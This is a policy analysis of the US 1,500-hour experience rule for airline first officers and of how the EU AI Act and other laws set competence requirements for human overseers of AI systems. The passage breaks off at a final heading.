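The families' alliance argued that a pilot with 1,500 hours is more likely than one with 500 to have met dangerous weather and other difficulties. It also wanted first officers to be qualified to take command, because a first officer who has to take over will probably already be in an emergency. Pay was part of its case. Regional first officers earned $17,000 to $19,000 a year, many owed large student loans, and some took second jobs. The alliance thought airlines could choose from thousands of experienced pilots if they offered $40,000 to $60,000. On this view, a high minimum helps partly because it makes airlines pay enough to attract experienced pilots.

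The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, which represented 28,000 pilots, supported more training but not as a substitute for flight hours. It argued that students in a simulator know what the lesson is about and their lives are never at risk, whereas airline flying is unpredictable. It pointed to Southwest Airlines, which required new pilots to have 2,500 hours and had gone 38 years without a passenger fatality. But one airline's record doesn't show how much of its safety came from its hiring standard rather than from everything else it did, and Southwest had adopted that standard without a law.

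ALPA was more flexible then than it is now. It told the FAA that new pilots used to spend years in small, slow aircraft before joining a jet crew, but that some were by then going straight into fast aircraft with 50 or more passengers. It supported a restricted ATP certificate for pilots with at least 750 hours.

Airlines and manufacturers wanted to count training instead of hours. JetBlue said any hours requirement meant to indicate knowledge and experience was an "unsound, arbitrary guess". Continental thought 1,500 hours was unrealistic because there was not enough flying outside the airlines for every future civilian pilot to accumulate that many. Boeing expected North American airlines to need 97,350 new pilots over 20 years, and warned that pilots might accumulate hours without caring what they learned.

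| Party | Fewest actual flight hours it would accept for a first officer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Families' alliance | 1,500 |
| Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations | 1,500 |
| ALPA | 750 in its comments to the FAA |
| IATA | 750 in most cases |
| Continental | 750 |
| JetBlue | 500 |
| Boeing | No fixed minimum |

None of these figures came from a study of how safely pilots fly with different amounts of experience. Nearly every party had a financial interest in the figure it supported. Airlines wanted a larger supply of pilots, Boeing needed crews for the aircraft it sold, and union members can bargain for higher pay when qualified pilots are scarce. The families had no financial interest, but they had no better data than anyone else.

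### How the committee counted to 1,500

An executive of the Regional Airline Association, the regional carriers' trade body, chaired the advisory committee, and ALPA says that it was co-chair. The majority kept the figure of 1,500 hours but let pilots make up much of it with credits for education and for certain kinds of flying. Only 500 hours had to be real. A university graduate could have qualified like this:

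| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Actual flight time | 500 |
| Accredited four-year university flight programme | 350 |
| Flight instructor certificate and two further instructor ratings | 200 |
| Advanced jet course leading to a type rating | 250 |
| Extra credit for 200 hours spent teaching | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,500** |

The last credit counts some actual flight time twice. The committee proposed this for flying it considered especially relevant, such as instructing or flying in multi-pilot aircraft, but not for towing banners or patrolling pipelines.

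Perkinson, writing for ALPA in 2026, says that the committee "affirmed the merit" of a minimum-hours requirement. That is accurate, but it leaves out the 1,000 hours of credits and ALPA's own position. AVweb's *Committee Challenges New 1500 Hr Requirement For FO's* reported at the time that ALPA backed the committee's recommendations, while the coalition opposed them.

The majority based its credits on training records. It cited the first Pilot Source Study, in which recruits with 501 to 1,000 hours did best, and a study of more than 1,000 applicants at Atlantic Southeast Airlines. In the airline study, pilots from structured training programmes, who had a median of about 625 flight hours, did better in interviews and needed the least extra training. The alliance suggested that these pilots might do well because fellow graduates had told them how the airlines' interviews and courses worked.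 Both dissenting groups also objected that success in training does not show how safely someone flies, which is a limit of such records.

The alliance was also suspicious of the number 500, because graduates of accredited university programmes finish with about 500 hours. It believed the majority had chosen the figure first and then designed the credits to fit those programmes. The Aviation Accreditation Board International, which accredits these programmes, had a representative on the committee. The training records gave the majority some independent reason to favour these graduates, although the fit does look convenient.

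AOPA, the pilots' association, accepted the idea of credits but objected to their distribution. A student who learned from an independent instructor would get no credit, while a graduate of an accredited programme would get 350 hours, although both had to pass the same FAA tests. AOPA valued the difference at more than $61,000, based on aircraft rental at $175 an hour, and warned that many independent instructors and small schools could go out of business.

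Although the members fought over credits, they all wanted first officers to have a type rating, more advanced knowledge, and experience in multi-engine turbine aircraft with more than one pilot. The coalition, which defended the flight-hour requirement most firmly, also wanted applicants to have 500 hours in command and 500 in multi-engine aircraft. Both camps therefore believed that the kind of flying mattered. The 2013 rule required only 50 hours in multi-engine aircraft.

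### Reduced hours for graduates and military pilots

The FAA's final rule allowed much smaller reductions than the committee had proposed. It required at least 1,000 hours for most aviation graduates with a bachelor's degree and 750 for military pilots.

The military route has the largest reduction in required flight hours but the least training data to support it. The committee noted that the Pilot Source Study included too few military pilots to support any conclusion. It relied instead on its knowledge of how the armed forces train pilots. They select candidates strictly, remove many who fall short, teach them in complex turbine aircraft, and give them extensive practice in stalls, spins and upset recovery. These are good reasons to expect capable pilots, but they concern the quality of the training programme, not measured results.

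The lower flight-hour requirement gave universities a selling point but also more paperwork. According to Flying's *FAA Clarifies R-ATP Rule for Recent College Grads*, a graduate needs a certifying statement from the university to qualify with 1,000 hours instead of 1,500. The university can issue one only after the FAA has approved its curriculum and the university has reviewed the graduate's transcript. Some universities sought exemptions for people who had graduated before the system existed. Two equally skilled pilots could therefore need different numbers of hours because of when their universities obtained approval.

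At AOPA's rental price, a 500-hour reduction would be worth $87,500. Most pilots would save less, because many build their hours in paid work such as instructing. They would still reach an airline job sooner, which is valuable because airline pilots' pay and choice of routes depend on seniority.

### Republic's request for 750 hours

In April 2022 Republic Airways, a large regional carrier, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own LIFT Academy qualify with 750 hours, arguing that its programme resembled military training. The Regional Airline Association supported the request on the grounds that relevant, structured training would be safer than accumulating hours (Werfelman, *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?*). Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, also supported it, against the position of ALPA, the union he had once led.

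ALPA said that granting the request would undermine the most effective aviation safety law in US history. A Teamsters local representing 2,500 pilots at five regional airlines also objected, because it did not believe academic training could replace flying experience. ALPA had itself proposed 750 hours for a restricted certificate twelve years earlier. It could fairly reply that the years since had been unusually safe, although we cannot tell from the accident counts how much of that was due to the hours minimum.

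Flight schools joined the opposition. Flying's *Republic R-ATP Petition Draws Backlash From Airline Flight School Groups* reports that they feared instructors would leave sooner, which could lower the quality of teaching. They also had a commercial reason to worry, because the long wait for an airline job gives them a steady supply of new pilots willing to teach to build flight hours.

The FAA refused the request. AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition* reports that the agency found Republic's evidence, including past results from the academy, did not show that the programme was comparable enough to military training. The agency added that exemptions were not the way to solve an airline's hiring difficulties, even if those difficulties led to service cuts.

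Republic had chosen the military comparison, so the FAA was entitled to hold the company to it. But for passengers, a more useful comparison would have been between academy graduates with 750 hours and the pilots Republic would otherwise have hired with 1,500. Republic could have proposed a small trial in which both groups faced the same surprise failures in a simulator before any graduates flew passengers. The trial would not have required an exemption, because pilots do not need an ATP certificate to fly a simulator.

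### The 2023–24 fight in Congress

Congress took up the argument again in 2023, when the FAA's authorising law was due for renewal. One question was whether more simulator time should count toward the 1,500 hours.

The Regional Airline Association argued that pilots finish their formal training long before they reach the minimum hours, and that skills relevant to airline flying fade while they build those hours. It said airlines then have to provide remedial training and still see more failures. Recruits' training records did get worse after 2013, which is consistent with this argument, but changes in who applied could explain much of the decline. The experiments on skill retention also make the argument plausible, particularly for procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

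The association's legal argument was weaker. The association said that the 2010 Act "specifically directs" the FAA to give credit for academic courses that meet the Act's safety test. Under the Act, the FAA "may" give that credit but doesn't have to, as the families' alliance had pointed out in 2010.

In 2017 Senator John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, proposed an amendment to an FAA bill that was meant to put the quality of training ahead of quantity. According to Flying's *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1,500-hour Pilot Rule*, it would also have made hiring easier for regional airlines, and ALPA and several Democratic senators objected that it would "water down" safety standards. The 1,500-hour requirement stayed in place. The law Congress passed in May 2024 also kept it, but directed the FAA to set requirements for a new airline-run training course for pilots seeking the restricted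 certificate.

### An airline under different rules

Perkinson reports that in 2025 SkyWest, another regional carrier, won approval from the Department of Transportation for a subsidiary, SkyWest Charter, to carry passengers on scheduled flights as a commuter airline. The subsidiary flies 30-seat Bombardier CRJ200 jets under the rules for charter and commuter operators. Those rules do not require first officers to have 1,500 hours, so SkyWest did not need Congress to change the 1,500-hour requirement.

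The CRJ200 normally has about 50 seats. Removing 20 of them changes which rules apply, but the crew must still respond to a stall warning or an autopilot malfunction in the same way. ALPA calls the arrangement a way to sidestep the requirement. There are reasons to regulate smaller operations less strictly, since fewer people are at risk on each flight and the cost of compliance is spread over fewer tickets. Those reasons concern how much safety to pay for and do not imply that the first officer of a 30-seat jet needs less skill.

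### Bryan Bedford's change of position

Bryan Bedford ran Republic when it asked for the exemption. In 2025 President Trump nominated him to head the FAA. Relatives of the Buffalo victims attended his confirmation hearing on 11 June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Bryan Bedford, Nominee to Be Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration* (2025) contains the transcript.

The senators had already taken sides. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, praised Republic's academy and said that 1,500 hours of "mindless banner towing" was no way to train a commercial pilot. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, quoted Bedford's earlier statement that the rule did nothing to increase safety. In response, she cited a 99% fall in fatalities, a figure with the same weaknesses as ALPA's. She also said that Bedford had helped fund the lobbying to change the rule, and asked whether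 he would try to change it as head of the FAA.

Bedford replied that he would focus on air traffic control, staffing shortages and new technology. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025) reported that he declined to commit to keeping the requirement. The hearing record contains letters of support from the heads of 14 regional airlines, including Republic and SkyWest, and from ten former FAA leaders.

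By December, Bedford was in office and told the same Senate committee that he fully supported the rule combined with structured training. According to Perkinson, Bedford said he had "been a supporter of 1,500 hours" despite what some of the press might say. This claim is hard to reconcile with the statement Cantwell had quoted. He may have changed his mind or decided that reopening the issue would lose him support for his other plans. ALPA now cites him as an ally, but his endorsement is not evidence that the rule works.

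### A new course without credit for hours

The airline-run course that Congress ordered in 2024 began as a way to reduce the required flight hours. In 2016 another FAA advisory committee, ACT ARC, made up largely of industry representatives, proposed an "Enhanced Qualification Program" in its *Recommendation 16-8*. An airline would select candidates, teach them in an intensive course and track their results, and the candidates would receive additional credit toward the restricted ATP certificate. The National Air Disaster Foundation dissented. The other members supported the plan but disagreed about how to calculate the credit. That September, Fortune (2016) reported that the details would stay confidential until FAA officials decided what to do, and that some people feared the changes would reduce safety.

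Congress used the same name in the 2024 law and gave the FAA six months to set the requirements. The FAA published them on 31 July 2026, more than 20 months after the deadline. The FAA's *Enhanced Qualification Program* (2026) describes five phases, from an assessment of the candidate to training in a particular airline's procedures. Candidates must score at least 80% on every written test and then review what they got wrong.

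Graduates of the course no longer receive credit toward the required hours. An airline that offers it gains no regulatory privileges, and graduates must still complete the airline's full initial training, even for tasks the course has already covered. Airlines may still find the course worthwhile if it produces better recruits, but they no longer have the main incentive in the 2016 proposal.

Regional airlines could seek lower flight-hour requirements again without a new law. Airlines that train under a separate FAA scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program, can ask for a variance from the usual certification rules, including the experience requirements. The FAA notes that an airline could base such a request partly on elements of the new course, although completing the course would not be enough to justify it.

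### Was there a pilot shortage?

Republic and its allies said the rule was making pilots scarce. ALPA denied there was a shortage, and its *Strong Pilot Training Standards Keep Our Skies Safe* still does. In 2022, ALPA pointed out that the United States had produced nearly 52,000 pilots with full or restricted ATP certificates from mid-2013 to the end of 2021, while the industry had hired about 30,000.

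That comparison overstates how many pilots were available. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, notes in *Aviation Workforce* (2026) that certificate holders may be flying for the military, a foreign airline or a private company, or may have left aviation. The GAO also treats supply as the number of pilots available at a given wage. Some qualified people who would not fly for $52 an hour might fly for $93.

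The larger airlines found the pilots they needed. In April 2023, Ambrosi, ALPA's president, gave a House committee staffing figures for individual airlines. Across 11 large passenger and cargo carriers on his list, the number of pilots rose from 67,799 at the end of 2019 to 74,962 at the end of 2022, an increase of almost 11%. The regional airlines were short of pilots partly because these carriers had hired so many of theirs.

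GAO describes how this happened. Large airlines offered pilots early retirement when the pandemic began in 2020, then had too few when passengers returned. They hired more than 15,000 pilots in 2021 and 2022, many from regional airlines. The regional airlines' worst shortage was of captains. They could hire first officers with the required hours straight from flight schools, but a captain also needed 1,000 hours of airline or comparable experience. Without enough captains, the regional airlines flew less, so first officers took longer to gain the experience they needed for promotion.

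Lowering the first officers' minimum would therefore not have produced many captains quickly. It might have helped somewhat, because the Regional Airline Association told GAO that new first officers were also scarce. The same 2013 reform introduced the captains' requirement to guard against pairing two newcomers.

Regional airlines responded by raising pay. In 2024 dollars, the average for a first-year first officer at 12 regional airlines was:

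| Year | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $45 |
| 2021 | $52 |
| 2023 | $91 |
| 2024 | $93 |

A pilot paid for 900 hours a year would earn about $84,000 at the 2024 rate. That is near the top of the inflation-adjusted range the families' alliance asked for in 2010. One airline also offered new pilots $15,000 for signing and up to $150,000 for staying, although many such bonuses had ended by 2025.

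The 1,500-hour rule is unlikely to have raised pay on its own, because most of the increase came at least eight years after the rule took effect, when large airlines were hiring rapidly. But the rule probably made the increase larger, because replacing a departing pilot takes longer when the successor needs 1,500 hours. This benefited pilots at the expense of airlines and passengers, and it may have made pilots more willing to refuse unsafe work.

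The supply of pilots has since grown. New ATP certificates rose from 4,449 in 2017 to 9,513 in 2024, and enrolment at 31 university flight programmes rose by 67% over the same period. Teachers at five programmes attributed their enrolment growth to demand for pilots, though the reduced-hours route may also have attracted students. Training was still expensive in 2021, when a four-year degree with flight training cost an average of $85,745 for students who paid in-state fees and $138,511 for others.

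Nine large airlines hired about 22,600 pilots in 2022 and 2023 combined, but just over 4,000 in 2024, partly because new aircraft arrived late. Airlines told GAO in December 2025 that a lack of pilots was not limiting their planned schedules. The supply of pilots may tighten again. *Regional Airline Association CEO* (2026), published by the aviation research company CAPA, reports that the association's head said in May that hiring by major airlines had again outpaced the production of new pilots in the first three months of the year. GAO also cites ALPA data showing that about 3,000 working pilots will reach the mandatory retirement age of 65 each year until 2029.

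ALPA was therefore right that the country had many qualified pilots, and the regional airlines were right that they couldn't staff their flights. Each side's financial interests explain which fact it emphasized.

### Flights to small towns

Regional airlines also argued that the rule hurt small communities. In AVweb's *Regionals Press FAA For Training Options*, their association asks for new structured routes to the ATP certificate and blames a pilot shortage for large losses of air service. One large airline told GAO that in 2022 it had withdrawn regional flights from 29 airports, many of which serve small communities.

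These losses were real, but service had been declining for much longer. From 2000 to 2018, departures fell by 32% at small hub airports and 47% at still smaller ones, compared with 7% at large hubs. Among the causes, GAO lists higher costs, shrinking local populations, larger aircraft, travellers driving to bigger airports, and the change in pilot qualifications. The rule may well have made things worse, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other causes, and it came into force only after 13 of those 18 years had passed.

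A safety rule can be worth having even if it causes some towns to lose their flights. An assessment of the rule should include the added risk to people who drive instead. Neither the FAA's 2013 estimate nor the later lobbying established how many travellers would do so.

### What a number in a statute does

Putting the 1,500-hour minimum in a statute made it hard to weaken. Regional airlines badly needed pilots in 2022, and an agency free to set the number would have been under great pressure to lower it. The FAA could refuse Republic's request by pointing to the law. ALPA and the families see this firmness as the rule's main strength, and it would be if the minimum were well chosen.

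The same firmness makes a badly chosen number hard to change. Under the 2010 Act, the FAA may give credit for academic courses only if it determines that doing so would improve safety more than requiring the full hours. A course that was as safe and took half as long would fail this test. Fatal accidents are too rare to show that a course is better, and Congress never required similar proof that 1,500 hours was better than 750 or 1,000. The families' alliance was right in 2010 that the committee had no statistics showing its credits would make flying safer, but the alliance had none for the full 1,500 hours either.

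A fixed threshold also shifts lobbying toward the rules on who has to meet it. Universities sought credit for degrees, Republic asked to be treated like the military, and SkyWest moved some flights into another regulatory category. Each of these moves could affect how many hours a new first officer needed without changing the number in the law.

A planned review would have helped most. In 2013 the FAA said only that it might use later safety outcomes to reconsider how hours and training relate. The advisory committee had suggested a better source of evidence in 2010, when it proposed that every airline report the hours, education and qualifications of each new first officer every year, and give the FAA anonymous information on how first officers performed during and after training. The Regional Airline Association supported the annual reports but objected to including pay, which it considered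 commercially sensitive and unrelated to safety.

With both kinds of data, the FAA could have compared first officers who entered by different routes and followed them for years. In 2026, GAO found still no public data even on how many pilots regional airlines hire. The FAA requires airlines that offer its new training course to analyse whether the training works. But unless the FAA grants variances on hours, these analyses will cover only pilots who already meet the existing minimums.

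## What AI rules now require of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but sets no minimum hours, syllabus or examination for them. Companies and regulators have to work out what competence means, with help from technical standards that are still in draft. Congress, by contrast, wrote the flight hours required of pilots into law and left the FAA little discretion to change them. Rules for driverless vehicles and health insurance are more specific than the AI Act, mostly because they rely on an existing credential such as an engineering degree or a medical licence.

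### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act is addressed to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the provider must make possible, and they match the steps of the overseer's task closely:

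| Ability in Article 14 | Overseer's step |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Monitor and notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Monitor and notice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Diagnose |
| Decide to disregard, override or reverse the output | Decide |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Intervene |

The list describes what overseers should be able to do, but not how quickly they must act or what share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias, for example, is a modest goal, because explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error they made.

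Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 nevertheless sets a real standard of capability, because a human must be able to override the system and not merely be present. Bauer cites the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, under which a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who has no power to overturn its output.

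Bauer argues that regulators can see only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained an overseer. Procedure is a poor guide to capability. In one experiment Bauer cites, 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. But Bauer goes too far in suggesting that regulators cannot verify capability. The Berlin experiments measured it by making the aid fail, and a regulator could do the same by planting errors.

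### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

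Requiring two reviewers to confirm a match means that fewer false matches are accepted but more true ones are rejected. Suppose each reviewer confirms 30% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 0.3² = 9% of the false matches, but at least one will reject 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the true ones.

The two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a close lookalike can fool both. Suppose half of the false matches are lookalikes that fool each reviewer 55% of the time, and the other half fool each reviewer 5% of the time. Each reviewer still confirms 30% of false matches on average, but about 15% are now confirmed by both. Requiring reviewers to check separately is sensible because it at least prevents one from swaying the other.

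The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

### Who chooses and trains the overseers

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, is mainly responsible for choosing the overseers. Article 26(2), as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A qualification cannot provide that support. For example, a bank could arguably breach the requirement by giving a well-trained loan officer only 30 seconds to review each of the AI's refusals.

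The Act otherwise lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It doesn't require overseers to hold a particular degree or be retested every year. VDE, a German engineering association, writes that providers must also ensure that overseers have proper skills and authority. In practice, a provider can describe the skills needed to oversee its system, but it seldom chooses the overseers.

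Deployers have other duties that could show how well oversight works. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep any system-generated logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, a deployer could compare how often different overseers reject the AI's output, but the logs would not reveal errors that everyone missed.

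It is also unclear what the training should contain. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter said in 2024 that judges, for example, have extensive legal training, but that there was little research on what would help them assess an AI's advice. The experiments since then are more informative about radiologists and programmers than about judges.

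Some deployers may lack the information they need to design a training course. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a checklist for companies that build recruitment software on another firm's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that these companies may struggle to get technical information from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the software. A recruiter cannot practise on a model's typical mistakes if neither the employer nor the software company knows what they are.

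### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the wording of Article 14 but weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

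The AI Act previously required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who operate and use AI. It now requires them to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

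According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the original proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the duty with encouragement. The final law also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance. The board of national representatives that advises on the Act must recommend common objectives. These could eventually form an informal syllabus, but employers would still not have to show that anyone had learned it.

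The amendment also delayed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the duty on AI literacy |
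| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |
| August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems that public authorities use |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems are those used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Until December 2027, the AI literacy duty is therefore the only one of these duties in force, and it is the weakest. Because of the delay, nobody can compare oversight before and after the competence requirement until 2028 at the earliest. Meanwhile, deployers could measure how many errors their current overseers catch, which would give them a baseline that was missing when Congress changed the pilot rules.

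Many overseers will remain outside these articles even after 2028. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in products covered by a separate group of EU laws, including those on aircraft and motor vehicles. Airline pilots and the safety drivers of self-driving cars, whose work has supplied much of the evidence on oversight, follow their own industries' rules.

AI agents may also fall outside the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A programmer who supervises a coding agent might have no duties under Article 14 or 26. The paper also argues that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because companies build them to work largely without people.

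### Standards that could fill the gap

The Act relies on technical standards to turn its general wording into detailed requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has commissioned and formally recognised) can generally presume it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. A standard could therefore work much like a syllabus or an examination without any change in the law.

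The most relevant standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists it in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as a European draft on human oversight. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. In late 2025, a single draft still covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, referred to that earlier draft in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which offers practical recommendations until the standards are ready.

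DIN has published the new draft's contents list, which includes clauses on several problems that the experiments and crash investigations revealed. The clauses cover testing for automation bias, training material for overseers, the time available to react, and what to do when overseers are overloaded. The list also separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and review after the event. This distinction is useful because people who wait for an alert will miss errors that do not trigger one.

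The draft's contents list has a clause on "reviewer competency requirements" only under remote biometric identification. For other systems, the nearest equivalent is the clause on training material. The draft has this emphasis because, according to the scope published by DIN, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider can supply a training manual and test whether the design encourages automation bias, but it cannot easily test everyone a customer later assigns to oversee the system.

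Other standards are further from the overseer's job. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is an international draft for organisations of all types, but it offers guidance and does not set a qualification. The draft in NEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) defines the knowledge, skills and attitudes required for a job, but that job is AI ethicist, which calls for a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) gives July 2027 as the standard's publication date. Europe may therefore have a competence standard for AI ethicists before it has one for most of the people who can stop an AI system.

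Outsiders have had trouble following this work. Reading DIN's draft on oversight cost at least €105.20. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The dispute over pilot hours is one reason this openness matters, because nearly every group that proposed a figure had a financial interest in it.

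### How an inspector might check competence

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) shows how easily an auditor could turn the Act into a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has learned about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A company could tick all three without knowing whether its overseers catch any errors.

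The alternative is to test overseers by having them monitor a system for a set time and recording whether they detect its bad outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues note that this takes money and expertise in psychology, and that the results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, since a new version of the AI or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete.

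They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear answer. But a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong, and this arrangement would not catch it. Randomly testing companies that had passed the checklist would show whether it works.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards as the best available. Small businesses may instead avoid useful systems for fear of breaking a rule they cannot interpret. The European Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

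Bauer proposes certifying oversight with money instead of an examination. A company that sells AI-assisted expert work would promise its client a fixed payment if the work fails and the client can prove it. If a failure costs the client v and the client can prove it with probability θ, the payment L fully compensates the client on average when

L ≥ v / θ.

If a client can prove a €100,000 loss half the time, the payment would have to be at least €200,000. A company with poor overseers could not afford many such payments, so the promise would be evidence of good oversight.

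The idea rewards results rather than attendance at a course, but courts may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has allowed such a payment on the grounds that it helps maintain human oversight. Failures are also rare, so a company with poor overseers might go for years without having to pay. A test with seeded errors would expose those overseers much sooner.

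### Drivers, engineers and doctors as overseers

Germany has gone further than the EU in specifying who may oversee an automated system. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and, when it is stuck, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly. A 2022 ordinance under the law required supervisors to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer, and either an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field.

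An engineering degree should help an overseer diagnose why a vehicle has stopped. It is less obviously useful for judging whether it is safe to drive round a parked lorry, which experienced drivers without degrees do every day. Requiring the degree also limits how many people can do the job.

California required less in its 2018 regulations on driverless testing. A remote operator needed a driving licence of the right class, and the company testing the vehicles had to certify that the operator had completed the company's training programme. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing the companies that run driverless services and leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. The German approach puts more weight on the individual's background, while the British one makes it easier to hold the company responsible for staffing, working hours and equipment as well.

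The FAA took a similar view of highly automated drones when it proposed rules in August 2025 for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the older rules, someone who flies a small drone commercially has to pass an FAA knowledge test. Under the proposal, the people supervising the automated flights would not need an individual pilot certificate. The company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation and flight coordinators to oversee the flights, and would have to train them.

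The same agency enforces the 1,500-hour rule for airline first officers. The difference is partly justified, because a drone carries no passengers and its supervisor may never steer it by hand. But it also shows that regulators can respond to automation in very different ways. The airline rules assume a pilot must be able to take over from the machine, while the drone proposal relies more on the machine and the company's procedures.

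Health insurance rules rely on a professional licence as the qualification. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI when they review treatment requests. However, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issue may deny a request as not medically necessary. Arizona adopted a similar law in 2025 that requires a medical director to review such denials individually.

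These laws reserve the decision for someone with subject knowledge, the qualification with the most consistent support in the experiments on people checking AI. The laws do not require the doctor to practise on the AI's known errors, and a licence does not guarantee that the doctor has time to read the file before signing the denial. The laws also guard only against wrongful denials, since an insurer can let AI approve a request without asking a doctor.

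US federal agencies have a training duty that resembles the EU's but is more specific. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, agencies must train and assess the operators of "high-impact" AI so that they can interpret its output and manage its risks. AI is high-impact if it significantly affects people's rights or safety. Each agency decides what the assessment involves, so it could be a short online quiz or a realistic exercise in which some of the system's outputs are wrong.

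The table compares these rules with the requirements for airline first officers, who must demonstrate their skill before they start and at intervals afterwards.

| Rule | Who is covered | Kind of requirement | Who checks | Is performance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk AI | Abilities that the system's design must make possible | Provider and national authorities | Not required by the article; the draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias |
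| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Two reviewers per match | Competence and training, content unspecified | Deployer and national authorities | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers whom deployers assign | Competence and training, content unspecified | Deployer and national authorities | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI | Support for AI literacy | National authorities | No, and no individual has to reach a set level |
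| German ordinance of 2022 | Technical supervisors of driverless vehicles | Formal education, training and driving licence | Vehicle operator and authorities | No minimum rate of errors caught |
| California's 2018 testing rules | Remote operators of driverless test vehicles | Driving licence and company training | Company certifies to the state | No minimum rate of errors caught |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies running driverless services | Operator licence, with details left to regulations | Licensing authority | Not specified in the Act |
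| FAA drone proposal of 2025 | Operations supervisors and flight coordinators | Company training | Company, under FAA supervision | No minimum rate of errors caught |
| California's SB 1120 | Clinicians who deny treatment requests | Professional licence and clinical competence | State insurance regulators | Licensing exams test medicine, not the detection of AI errors |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal staff operating high-impact AI | Training and assessment | The agency itself | The agency decides how |
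| US airline rules since 2013 | First officers | Experience, training, certification and periodic rechecking | FAA and airlines | Yes, in flight tests and recurrent checks |

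## What competence standard the evidence supports for AI overseers

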